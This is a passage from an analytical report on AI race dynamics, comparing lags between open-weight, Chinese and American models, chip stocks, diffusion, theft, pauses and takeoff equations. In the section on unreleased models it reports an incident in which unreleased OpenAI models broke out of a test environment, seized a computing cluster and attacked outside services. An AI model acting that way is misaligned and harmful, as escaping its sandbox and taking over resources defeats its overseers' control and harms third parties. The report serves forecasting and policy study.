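Mozilla also found that the open models' horizon was doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but that is a long extrapolation from so few models.

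Even on a single index, the estimated lag in months depends on the method. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on its Capabilities Index, with an average gap of eight points. But eight points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. At the 15 points a year that the AI Futures Project cites, an eight-point gain would take a little over six months. Much of the difference between these estimates may arise because frontier scores rise in jumps, in which case Epoch AI and CAISI disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

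### Two months behind or eight

The measured gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek's own results put it about level with American models that were two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker of open-weight models, put it 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. CAISI's eight-month estimate came from tests it had chosen before seeing the results, including some that no developer could have trained on.

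DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, scoring 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% in one mathematics competition and 74% to its 81% in software repair. The gaps were much larger on less familiar tasks. DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, and they scored 46% and 79% on a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders had seen.

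*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models were further behind on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). This may be because developers train their models on material that resembles the public tests. Scores near 100% also hide differences between models, as Fogelson and colleagues' work on tests with a maximum score would predict.

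The lag also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking and computer security. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, did well on general tests in July 2026 but much worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the best models did so in about 20.

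| Test | Measured by | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests chosen by DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, November–December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months, then 3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| METR time horizons, September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight models | 4.4 months |
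| Epoch's index for hacking and security | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Five subjects, including private tests, April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide to automated research, because a developer's own research problems are also new to the model. But CAISI's estimate is from the spring, and Moonshot has released two stronger models since.

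A gap measured on a single date can also mislead. On 1 September the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. Three months later Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released better models in between. Expert opinion also shifts with the date. After Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By November Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months.

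### The leading American companies

The public trackers rarely report the lag between American companies, but their scores allow a rough estimate. In CAISI's April results, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, which is 261 points below GPT-5.5. The American frontier had risen by about 460 points in the roughly eight months since GPT-5, so 261 points is about four and a half months of progress. Opus 4.6 was already two months old, so the lag between the companies is around two and a half months. This estimate compares only two models, and the margins of error on their scores equal more than half a month of progress.

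Anthropic soon caught up. In Raschka's data it was the first company to reach 323 points, in June, and 337 points, in September, and its Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 on 3 December. The Progress Index uses different tests from CAISI's, so the lead may not have changed as quickly as this suggests. Still, the results are closer to Arbel and Tokson's description of companies that keep overtaking each other than to a single leader months ahead.

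Other recent results also suggest a small gap between the top closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed them by 11 to 12 points, which implies that they were about a point apart. If Kimi's 93-day lag applied to this index too, a point would correspond to about eight days. In the simulated network attack, the most successful closed model completed all 32 steps in seven of its ten attempts and the next in six, a difference too small to rank them.

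However, "the leading American companies" may mean only two or three at any time. In July 2026, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index, so every other American company's best public model was behind a Chinese one.

### How many chips each side has

Chinese developers are much further behind in computing power than in test scores. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units on four buildings and estimated a power capacity of 286 megawatts from the heat the units could remove. Three of the buildings seemed to be running, and they used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that these held about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That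 is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Two other Chinese sites might be slightly larger than Horinger. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At Cottier and Bye's conversion rate, those chips together would have about 60% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

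Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the gap between the two countries, because China also has foreign chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. But Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much total computing power as China, and Wang estimates seven times as much. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. That is over five times the power capacity of the Horinger buildings, and Nvidia's chips also do more work per watt. Estimates that miss smuggled chips will make Chinese developers look more efficient than they are.

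### How fast methods spread

With so few chips, Chinese developers would be falling behind quickly if they relied only on their own research. In Gan's model, a ninth of the chips gives a third of the research speed, so in a year China would make four months' worth of American progress and its lag would grow by eight months. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has risen only from three months to four. Copying or better use of chips must therefore account for most of China's progress, which is consistent with Gan's inference that about 80% of it comes from diffusion.

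DeepSeek's R1 is still the clearest case of a method spreading. It came out 130 days after the preview of OpenAI's o1, the lag in Raschka's data, and about a month and a half after the full version. A newsletter article from Epoch AI discusses how DeepSeek apparently caught up with less training compute. Its author's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, a rival with a ninth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in a little over eleven months without buying more chips. Across the 80% range, it would take from about seven months to more than three years.

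Most of the measured lags are shorter than eleven months. The rival's growing stock of chips explains some of the difference, and distillation may explain more. The article cites an early demonstration in which DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. It argues that better data, including data generated by other models, probably accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. If so, a company that sells access to its best model gives rivals one of the main things they need to catch up.

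Recent American policy will test this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how the government and the AI companies moved in November to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation at the same time. He expects the American lead of three to six months to grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. If the lead grows that much while Chinese companies keep working as hard as before, it will be good evidence that they had depended on American chips and models. Models already in training may hide the effect for a few months.

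### What public models miss

Takeoff forecasts are about the best model a company has, while the trackers can only test models it has released. The difference between the two lags is simple to write down:

true lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay.

If Anthropic held each model for three months before releasing it and Moonshot held each of its models for one, a Moonshot that appeared three months behind in public releases would actually be five months behind. Between American companies, this correction could easily be larger than the public gap. A company whose releases are a month behind a competitor's could be a month ahead if it holds its models two months longer before release.

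Nobody outside the companies knows how long they wait to release their models. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. So OpenAI had capable models that weren't in the public rankings, but the incident doesn't show how far ahead of its released models they were. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between internal and public models, since a company would gain more by using its best model for research than by selling access to it.

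Differences in how much companies use AI in research are just as hard to see. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies don't appear to have published anything comparable to Anthropic's figure of 26% for August. IFP's first recommendation is that companies share this kind of information.

The effect on Anthropic's lead is probably still small. In Kwa's equation, having AI take over 26% of tasks makes research only 4 to 11% faster, so a rival without that help would lose at most a little over a month per year. This estimate leaves out AI's help with the other 74%, so the true effect is probably larger. It could also grow quickly if the share of tasks AI takes over keeps rising as fast as it did between March and August. Test results are mixed so far. According to IFP, Anthropic's own measurements put its recent Mythos models on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's data showed no speedup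 as of August.

### The closest scenario

The opening gaps in Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* are closer to the data than those in the other scenarios. At the start of 2027, it has two American companies one month behind the leader and a Chinese company more than six months behind. The one-month gap fits the small differences between the top closed models, and the gap of more than six months fits the private tests. On the general indexes, China is only two to four months behind, which is closer to Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028. AI 2027's range of 3 to 9 months describes the Chinese developers fairly well but is too long for the leader's closest American rivals.

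## Which assumptions produce clustered arrivals and which a runaway leader

Arrivals are clustered when several developers reach a milestone at nearly the same time and none is far more capable than the others. A runaway leader is a developer whose capability advantage keeps growing after it automates its research. In Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project, the leader pulls away from two companies that start one month behind it, so a close start does not guarantee clustered arrivals. The main forecasts differ in several assumptions that could determine which outcome occurs.

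| Case | Opening lag | Rivals | Computing power | Diffusion | Feedback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Over a year (2024) | China; American companies merge | US ahead, but China could catch up | Theft, unless security improves | Research 10 times faster | Runaway American lead, or none if China steals the model |
| Anthropic's 2028 scenarios | At least several months | China | US has about 11 times as much under strict controls | Distillation, unless policy stops it | Not quantified | Lead of 12–24 months and growing, or of a few months |
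| AI 2027 | 3–9 months | DeepCent and several American companies | OpenBrain 20%, DeepCent 10%, other Americans 50% | One large theft, and spies | Research 50 times faster by autumn 2027 | Runaway leader, or a tie that a merger breaks |
| Veld's scenario | 1 month (US), over 6 (China) | Two American, one Chinese | Elaris has more than OpenBrain | Two thefts, then leaked weights | As in AI 2027 | Leader pulls away, then first place changes hands twice |
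| Plan A | Varies | Dozens | Limited by treaty | All research public | Slowed by treaty | Clustered arrivals |
| Forethought's model with an identical rival | 4 months | One | Equal and fixed | None | Research 8 times faster at first | Gap grows for seven months, then narrows |
| Gan's two countries | 6 months | One | Follower's research is worth 1.7% of the leader's compute | 10.6% of the gap a month | Productivity rises tenfold | Follower arrives 9.5 months later |
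| Gan's three labs | None | Two | Equal | None | Productivity rises tenfold | All arrive together |
| Burtsev's closed laboratories | Not given | Two | Not modelled | Weak | Only the leader is at the threshold | Laboratories slowly drift apart |
| Sytsma's two blocs | 3–24 months | One | Grows with income | Varies | Varies | 100-fold income gap in 39–62% of runs |

The initial gap between developers is a poor predictor of the outcome. A one-month lead grows in Veld's scenario, while companies that start much further apart catch up in Plan A. Most of the cases with a lasting leader combine strong feedback with little copying. But the cases differ in several assumptions at once, so comparing them can't show which one is responsible. That would require changing one assumption at a time in a single model.

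### The same takeoff with fewer chips

Gan's equation for the leader is simple enough to use for this. Without diffusion, a developer's pace is

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε,

and, as before, the leader takes 18 months to raise F from 0 to 1 while its research productivity, φ, rises tenfold. Suppose a follower builds its own Automated Coder six months after the leader did and copies nothing. The results below are new calculations from the equation, not figures that Gan published.

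Dividing both sides by φ(F) separates the effort that a step in capability requires from the effort that a developer supplies:

dF / φ(F) = (xK)^ε dt.

Because productivity rises tenfold, the effort required to get from 0 to F is proportional to 1 − 10^(−F), which is 0.9 for the whole distance. The effort supplied each month doubles every year, since computing power quadruples and research speed rises with its square root. Let κ be the follower's research speed relative to the leader's at the same capability and date. By month t, the follower has supplied this share of the total effort:

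s(t) = κ · (2^(t/12) − 2^(6/12)) / (2^(18/12) − 1).

The follower finishes when s reaches 1. If it has the same computing power as the leader, κ is 1, so 2^(t/12) has to reach 3.24, which happens in month 20.4. With half the leader's computing power, κ is 0.71 and the follower finishes in month 24. With a quarter, κ is 0.5 and it finishes in month 28.1.

The follower's capability when the leader finishes comes from the same share:

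F = −log₁₀(1 − 0.9 · s(18)).

By then the three followers have supplied 77%, 55% and 39% of the effort. The last column of the next table shows how long the leader could pause in month 15, when it is halfway up the scale, and still finish first.

| Follower's computing power | Finishes after the leader by | Capability when the leader finishes | Longest pause the leader can afford in month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
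| Same as the leader's | 2.4 months | 0.52 | 2.8 months |
| Half | 6.0 months | 0.29 | 6.9 months |
| A quarter | 10.1 months | 0.19 | 11.5 months |

In the first row, the arrivals are close in time but the gap in capability is large. The equally equipped follower finishes only 2.4 months after the leader, but it is barely halfway up the scale when the leader reaches the top. By then it has done 77% of the work, and the remaining 23% covers the rest of the scale because research is much more productive with a better model. At the leader's starting pace, that gap would take more than three years to cover.

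So the two developers arrive close together, but for ten weeks one is far more capable than the other. How much this lead matters depends on what a developer can do in ten weeks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that even winning the race would let a developer dominate everyone else completely. Chan and colleagues note that AI might improve defence more than attack in some fields, which would make a lead less dangerous.

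The follower's lag shrinks from six months to 2.4 because both developers keep buying chips. If both stopped adding chips, the lag would stay at six months and the follower would be at 0.40 when the leader finished. In Gan's own version of this case, the follower starts six months behind in capability and arrives within two months of the leader. Its extra chips get it to the Automated Coder after about four and a half months.

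The assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing power has a limited effect on how late the followers finish. If speed rose in direct proportion to computing power, the equally equipped follower would finish one month late. If it rose only with the fourth root, that follower would finish 3.7 months late. The follower with half the computing power finishes six months late in every case, because it repeats the leader's path.

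More computing power can also make up for a shorter lead. Suppose the leader wants to be able to halt for 6.9 months at the start of the takeoff before a rival catches up. In Gan's equations without diffusion, it needs a lead of 11.6 months over a rival with the same computing power, 7.3 months over one with half as much, and 4.9 months over one with a quarter. Having four times the rival's computing power therefore shortens the required lead by nearly seven months. This helps explain how AI 2027 and Anthropic can both describe a strong position for the United States without agreeing on the lag.

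### Changing one assumption at a time

The baseline for the next table is the follower that has half the leader's computing power and crosses the threshold six months late. Each row changes one assumption, and the rows are ordered from the smallest resulting capability gap between the two developers to the largest.

| Change | Follower finishes after the leader by | Follower's capability when the leader finishes |
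|---|---|---|
| Follower steals the leader's model in month 15 | 1.1 months | 0.78 |
| Leader pauses for six months in month 15 | 0.8 months | 0.78 |
| Follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month by copying | 2.2 months | 0.59 |
| Better models don't make research more productive | 6.0 months | 0.55 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | 2.4 months | 0.52 |
| Follower crosses the threshold one month late | 4.4 months | 0.42 |
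| Takeoff lasts 36 months | 6.0 months | 0.40 |
| No change | 6.0 months | 0.29 |
| Follower has a quarter of the leader's computing power | 10.1 months | 0.19 |
| Research productivity rises a hundredfold | 6.0 months | 0.17 |
| Follower crosses the threshold 12 months late | 8.4 months | 0.15 |
| Takeoff lasts 6 months | 6.0 months | 0 |

By this measure, the assumptions that matter most are whether the leader stops and whether it keeps sole control of its model. Copying comes next, followed by feedback and relative computing power, which matter about equally. The opening lag matters less than any of these. Even a follower that crossed the threshold on the same day as the leader would finish four months later if it had half the chips. Takeoff speed has the largest effect toward a runaway leader, since in a six-month takeoff the leader finishes just as the follower begins.

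The ranking depends on the size of each change, and the changes are not equally likely. Theft of a frontier model during a takeoff is a single event that may never happen, while computing power is already unequal. For a forecaster who thinks theft and pauses are unlikely, chips, copying and feedback matter most.

### Feedback changes the gap more than the delay

The follower is six months late in all four rows of the table that change the feedback or the length of the takeoff. Gan points out that, without diffusion, the relation between computing power and time is the same whatever the shape of φ. For a takeoff of a given length, the dispute over how strongly AI speeds up its own development therefore matters for the size of the gap but not for how long the follower takes to finish. In practice, stronger feedback would also shorten the takeoff, and the last row shows how much that helps the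 leader.

The evidence on feedback is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three branches of AI research, all high enough for progress to accelerate. But they also cite data suggesting that software alone could not produce this acceleration if experiments need proportionally more chips as the largest training runs grow. Nobody knows yet whether experiments do need this. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers may get better at extrapolating from them.

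Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, but identifies a limit that most of the models above leave out. AI improves in steps, because each system has to build, train and test its successor, and Ord calls the length of one step the generation time. He proves that capability can grow without bound in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every step takes at least some minimum time, capability may still grow extremely fast, but it can't become infinite by a given date.

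Ord uses an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that shows why this matters for a rival. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. A rival six months behind has finished only three doublings by then, so its computers are eight times as fast as at the start.

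If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because someone has to build the new machines, the leader can finish at most two doublings in six months. The rival is then never more than two doublings behind, and its computers are at worst a quarter as fast. The leader stays ahead without running away, though the gap could still grow if each step brought a larger improvement than the last, which Ord's results allow. This makes the minimum length of a training cycle one of the more useful things to measure.

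### Copying helps a strong follower most

At the rate Gan fitted, a follower that copies the leader closes 10.6% of the gap each month, or about a quarter of it in three months. The leader covers half the scale in its last three months, so copying at this rate can't stop the gap from widening at the end of the takeoff. A follower with little research capacity of its own still arrives 9.5 months after the leader. With half the leader's computing power and the same rate of copying, it would arrive only 2.2 months after. Copying brings the follower to a level where its own research is productive, but it needs chips to do that research.

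*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, illustrates how companies might quickly copy each other's advances. In one ending, a company called FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in AI agents in 2027. Rivals hire away its researchers and learn how it was done, and four months later OmniAI releases a comparable model. Progress in this scenario has been slowing, so four months is a modest gap. If FrontierAI had been making a year's progress every five weeks, the same four months would have left OmniAI more than three years of ordinary progress behind.

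Hiring probably can't speed up as much as research does, so this kind of copying would do little to keep arrivals clustered in a fast takeoff.

### Chance

All these calculations give each developer a fixed arrival date, but failed training runs, late chip deliveries and lucky discoveries can shift the real dates. Suppose equally good developers have independent arrival dates drawn from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The average gap between the first and second arrivals is then 1.13σ with two developers, 0.85σ with three and 0.67σ with five. More competitors make it likelier that someone finishes soon after the winner.

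If σ is six months and three developers are assumed to be equally good, the first reaches the threshold about five months before the second on average. So a developer could have a large lead at that point without any lasting advantage in talent or chips.

Their dates are unlikely to be independent, though. The leading companies buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire from each other, so whatever delays one often delays the rest. If c is the correlation between any two arrival dates, the average gap is multiplied by √(1 − c). A correlation of 0.9 would cut the five months to 1.6, and a correlation of about 0.96 would cut them to one.

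Even a gap of 1.6 months can matter. In the version of Gan's equation above, a rival with the same computing power that finishes this far behind the leader is at about 0.63 on the scale when the leader reaches 1. With two developers, the gap is more than twice the average about one time in nine.

A normal distribution suits projects that consist of many small steps. If crossing the threshold depended on one discovery, the gaps between companies could be larger relative to the total time. Suppose each of three companies has the same constant chance of making the discovery in any month and would need a year on average. The first would succeed after about four months, and the next would need about six more unless it could copy the first. In this case, clustering depends almost entirely on how quickly the discovery leaks.

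Chance can explain why one developer is first, but its lead would keep growing only with feedback or some advantage from being first.

### Theft and secrecy

Theft makes clustered arrivals more likely, and both *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 rely on it to keep China in the race. In the half-compute case, a follower gains more by stealing the leader's model later. It finishes 3.3 months after the leader if it steals the model in month 6, 2.0 months after if it steals it in month 12, and 1.1 months after if it steals it in month 15. If the Chinese government in AI 2027 gets only one chance at theft, this supports its decision to pass up a weaker model and wait for a better one.

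The best objection is that the theft has to succeed when the leader is most alert. By month 15 the leader knows what it stands to lose and has AI systems that can watch its networks around the clock, but those systems also give the thief better tools. Because of the danger of theft, Lifland and colleagues reach the unusual conclusion that slowing down while improving security as fast as possible might leave the United States with a longer lead at superhuman levels. American companies are far from secure against states, so racing ahead could simply mean that China gets each new capability right after they do.

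Secrecy helps a leader run away by slowing copying, as in *Situational Awareness*, and by hiding the size of its lead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study the second effect in a game between two firms that can race or pause. A firm that can see its rival's progress can respond if the rival pulls ahead, but if new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period before release, a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Longer delays make this more tempting. OpenBrain does something similar in *AI 2027* when it keeps its best models for its own research.

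A hidden lead is also harder for rivals to attack. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander suggests that if China expected America to reach superintelligence three months earlier, it could accept defeat, make a deal or bomb American data centres. An attack would narrow the gap by slowing the leader down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the main risks of racing. Most of the quantitative models do not account for such attacks, so they probably overstate how long a visible lead would last between hostile states.

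A company that keeps its best model for research can hide its progress more easily, which weakens the usual argument that secrecy fails because products reveal what is possible. Data centres that use as much electricity as a city would be hard to hide, but they reveal little about the models inside.

### Mergers by government order

A forced merger ends any clustering among the companies it combines and can give the merged company a runaway lead over foreign rivals. AI 2027's slowdown ending depends on such a merger, which raises OpenBrain's computing power from two to five times DeepCent's. In Gan's equation without diffusion, the same change would increase the lag of a follower that crosses the threshold six months late from 6 months to 11.5.

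A merger speeds up research less than the merged company may expect. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, going from 20% to 50% of the world's computing power raises it by less than 60%. Staff also have to learn new systems, and the chips may be in data centres that are hard to use together. If the merger takes six months to organise during an 18-month takeoff, the company loses much of the benefit.

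The political objection is stronger, because the owners of companies a few weeks apart would fight an order that made a competitor the winner. Chan and colleagues also warn that badly designed controls on AI research could let a government slow down every company except a favourite, which would produce a runaway leader without a merger.

Governments might also concentrate the industry without planning to. In "Big AI", a scenario by the Centre for Future Generations, a wave of deepfakes leads the United States to restrict open models in 2027. Investors move their money to closed systems. A few companies come to control the market without being ordered to merge, and smaller rivals that depended on open models lose ground.

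### A leader that slows for safety

Pauses are as important as theft in the ranking, and the events of AI 2027, Veld's scenario and Plan A all depend on them. In the half-compute case, if the leader pauses for six months starting in month 15, the follower catches up exactly. The leader then restarts with twice the follower's chips and finishes less than a month ahead. If both had the same number of chips, the leader would lose first place after a pause of only three months.

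A leader's margin over its follower depends on how it slows down as well as how much. Gan calculated the leader's minimum lead, meaning how long it could halt at the most dangerous moment of the takeoff before the follower caught up. In an unrestricted race, the minimum lead is 9.9 months. It falls to 4.5 months if the leader puts 5% of its computing power into capability research throughout, and to 3.9 months if it has to do its research with older models. If the leader has to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit, the minimum lead is only 1.5 months. A risk limit slows the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous, so the follower can nearly catch up when both are highly capable.

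The leader can be cautious without shrinking its lead if it takes chips for safety research from serving customers rather than from capability research. Its minimum lead then stays at 9.9 months, but it loses revenue, which could eventually leave it with fewer chips.

Fudenberg and Koh show when a leader might slow down without a government order. In their game, the safe level of capability rises at a steady rate, and going beyond it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is great enough, the leader stops some distance beyond the safe level and waits until safety research or its rival catches up. The rival races until it draws level, and then the two advance together, so self-interest alone can produce clustered arrivals. If the danger is small, both firms race, and at intermediate levels of danger either pattern can last.

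The weakness of this argument is that the game gives both firms the same top speed, however capable their AI is. A firm that pauses can lose its lead, but its rival can't keep getting faster. If more capable AI sped up a firm's research, being overtaken would do much more harm, so pausing would be riskier than the game suggests. The game also assumes that the firms agree on how dangerous their systems are, whereas in AI 2027 and Veld's scenario the evidence of danger is ambiguous and the people in charge argue over what it means.

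### A ceiling on software gains

If software can improve only so far, a leader that reaches the limit has to wait for more chips while its rivals catch up. In Forethought's median case, this is why the gap with an identical rival begins to close within a year. Gundlach and colleagues rely on the same limit to argue that small developers eventually do nearly as well as large ones. Burtsev reaches a similar result with a limit on a developer's current methods. As the developer approaches that limit, each further step gets so much harder that AI's help with research can no longer compensate, and the acceleration ends.

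But the limit may come too late to matter, since by then the leader might be able to stop its rivals from ever reaching the same level. Burtsev notes that a new architecture or theory could allow progress beyond the limit, so there might be several bursts of acceleration with pauses between them. Rivals could catch up in each pause, and the developer that found the next method first would then take the lead. The previous leader would probably be first if finding the method takes more AI researchers, but the order could change each time if it takes a lucky idea.

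A shortage of chips could limit a developer's progress before its software reaches its own limit. Burtsev illustrates this with a superintelligence that needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. If the developer has eight times the computing power it needs when its software reaches AGI, chips never hold it back. With only twice as much, it runs short before superintelligence and the takeoff takes longer. These ratios are invented, but they suggest an exception to the rule that a limit helps the followers. A rival with plenty of spare chips could overtake a leader that has better software but too few chips to run it, while a rival with fewer chips than the leader would run short even sooner.

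### The need for a protagonist

Some forecasts depict a runaway leader partly because a story is easier to follow if the important decisions happen in one place. In AI 2027, one committee's vote decides what happens to the world. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they invented OpenBrain, the scenario's leading developer, to avoid singling out a real company, but that doesn't justify putting every competitor 3 to 9 months behind it.

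Some modellers treat several companies as one leader because a model with one developer is easier to solve and to fit to data.

The Centre for Future Generations states its assumption about competition more openly. It sorts its scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and by whether one developer dominates or several compete, so readers can see what changes with the number of serious competitors. But because that number is assumed, the scenarios can't show whether fast progress makes a dominant developer more likely, which researchers try to work out with the models.

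Following a single company can still be a reasonable simplification, since the race in Veld's scenario did not stay close even with two close competitors added. The competitors did change the story, because when the government shut down the leader's best model, another American company was ready to take the leader's place.
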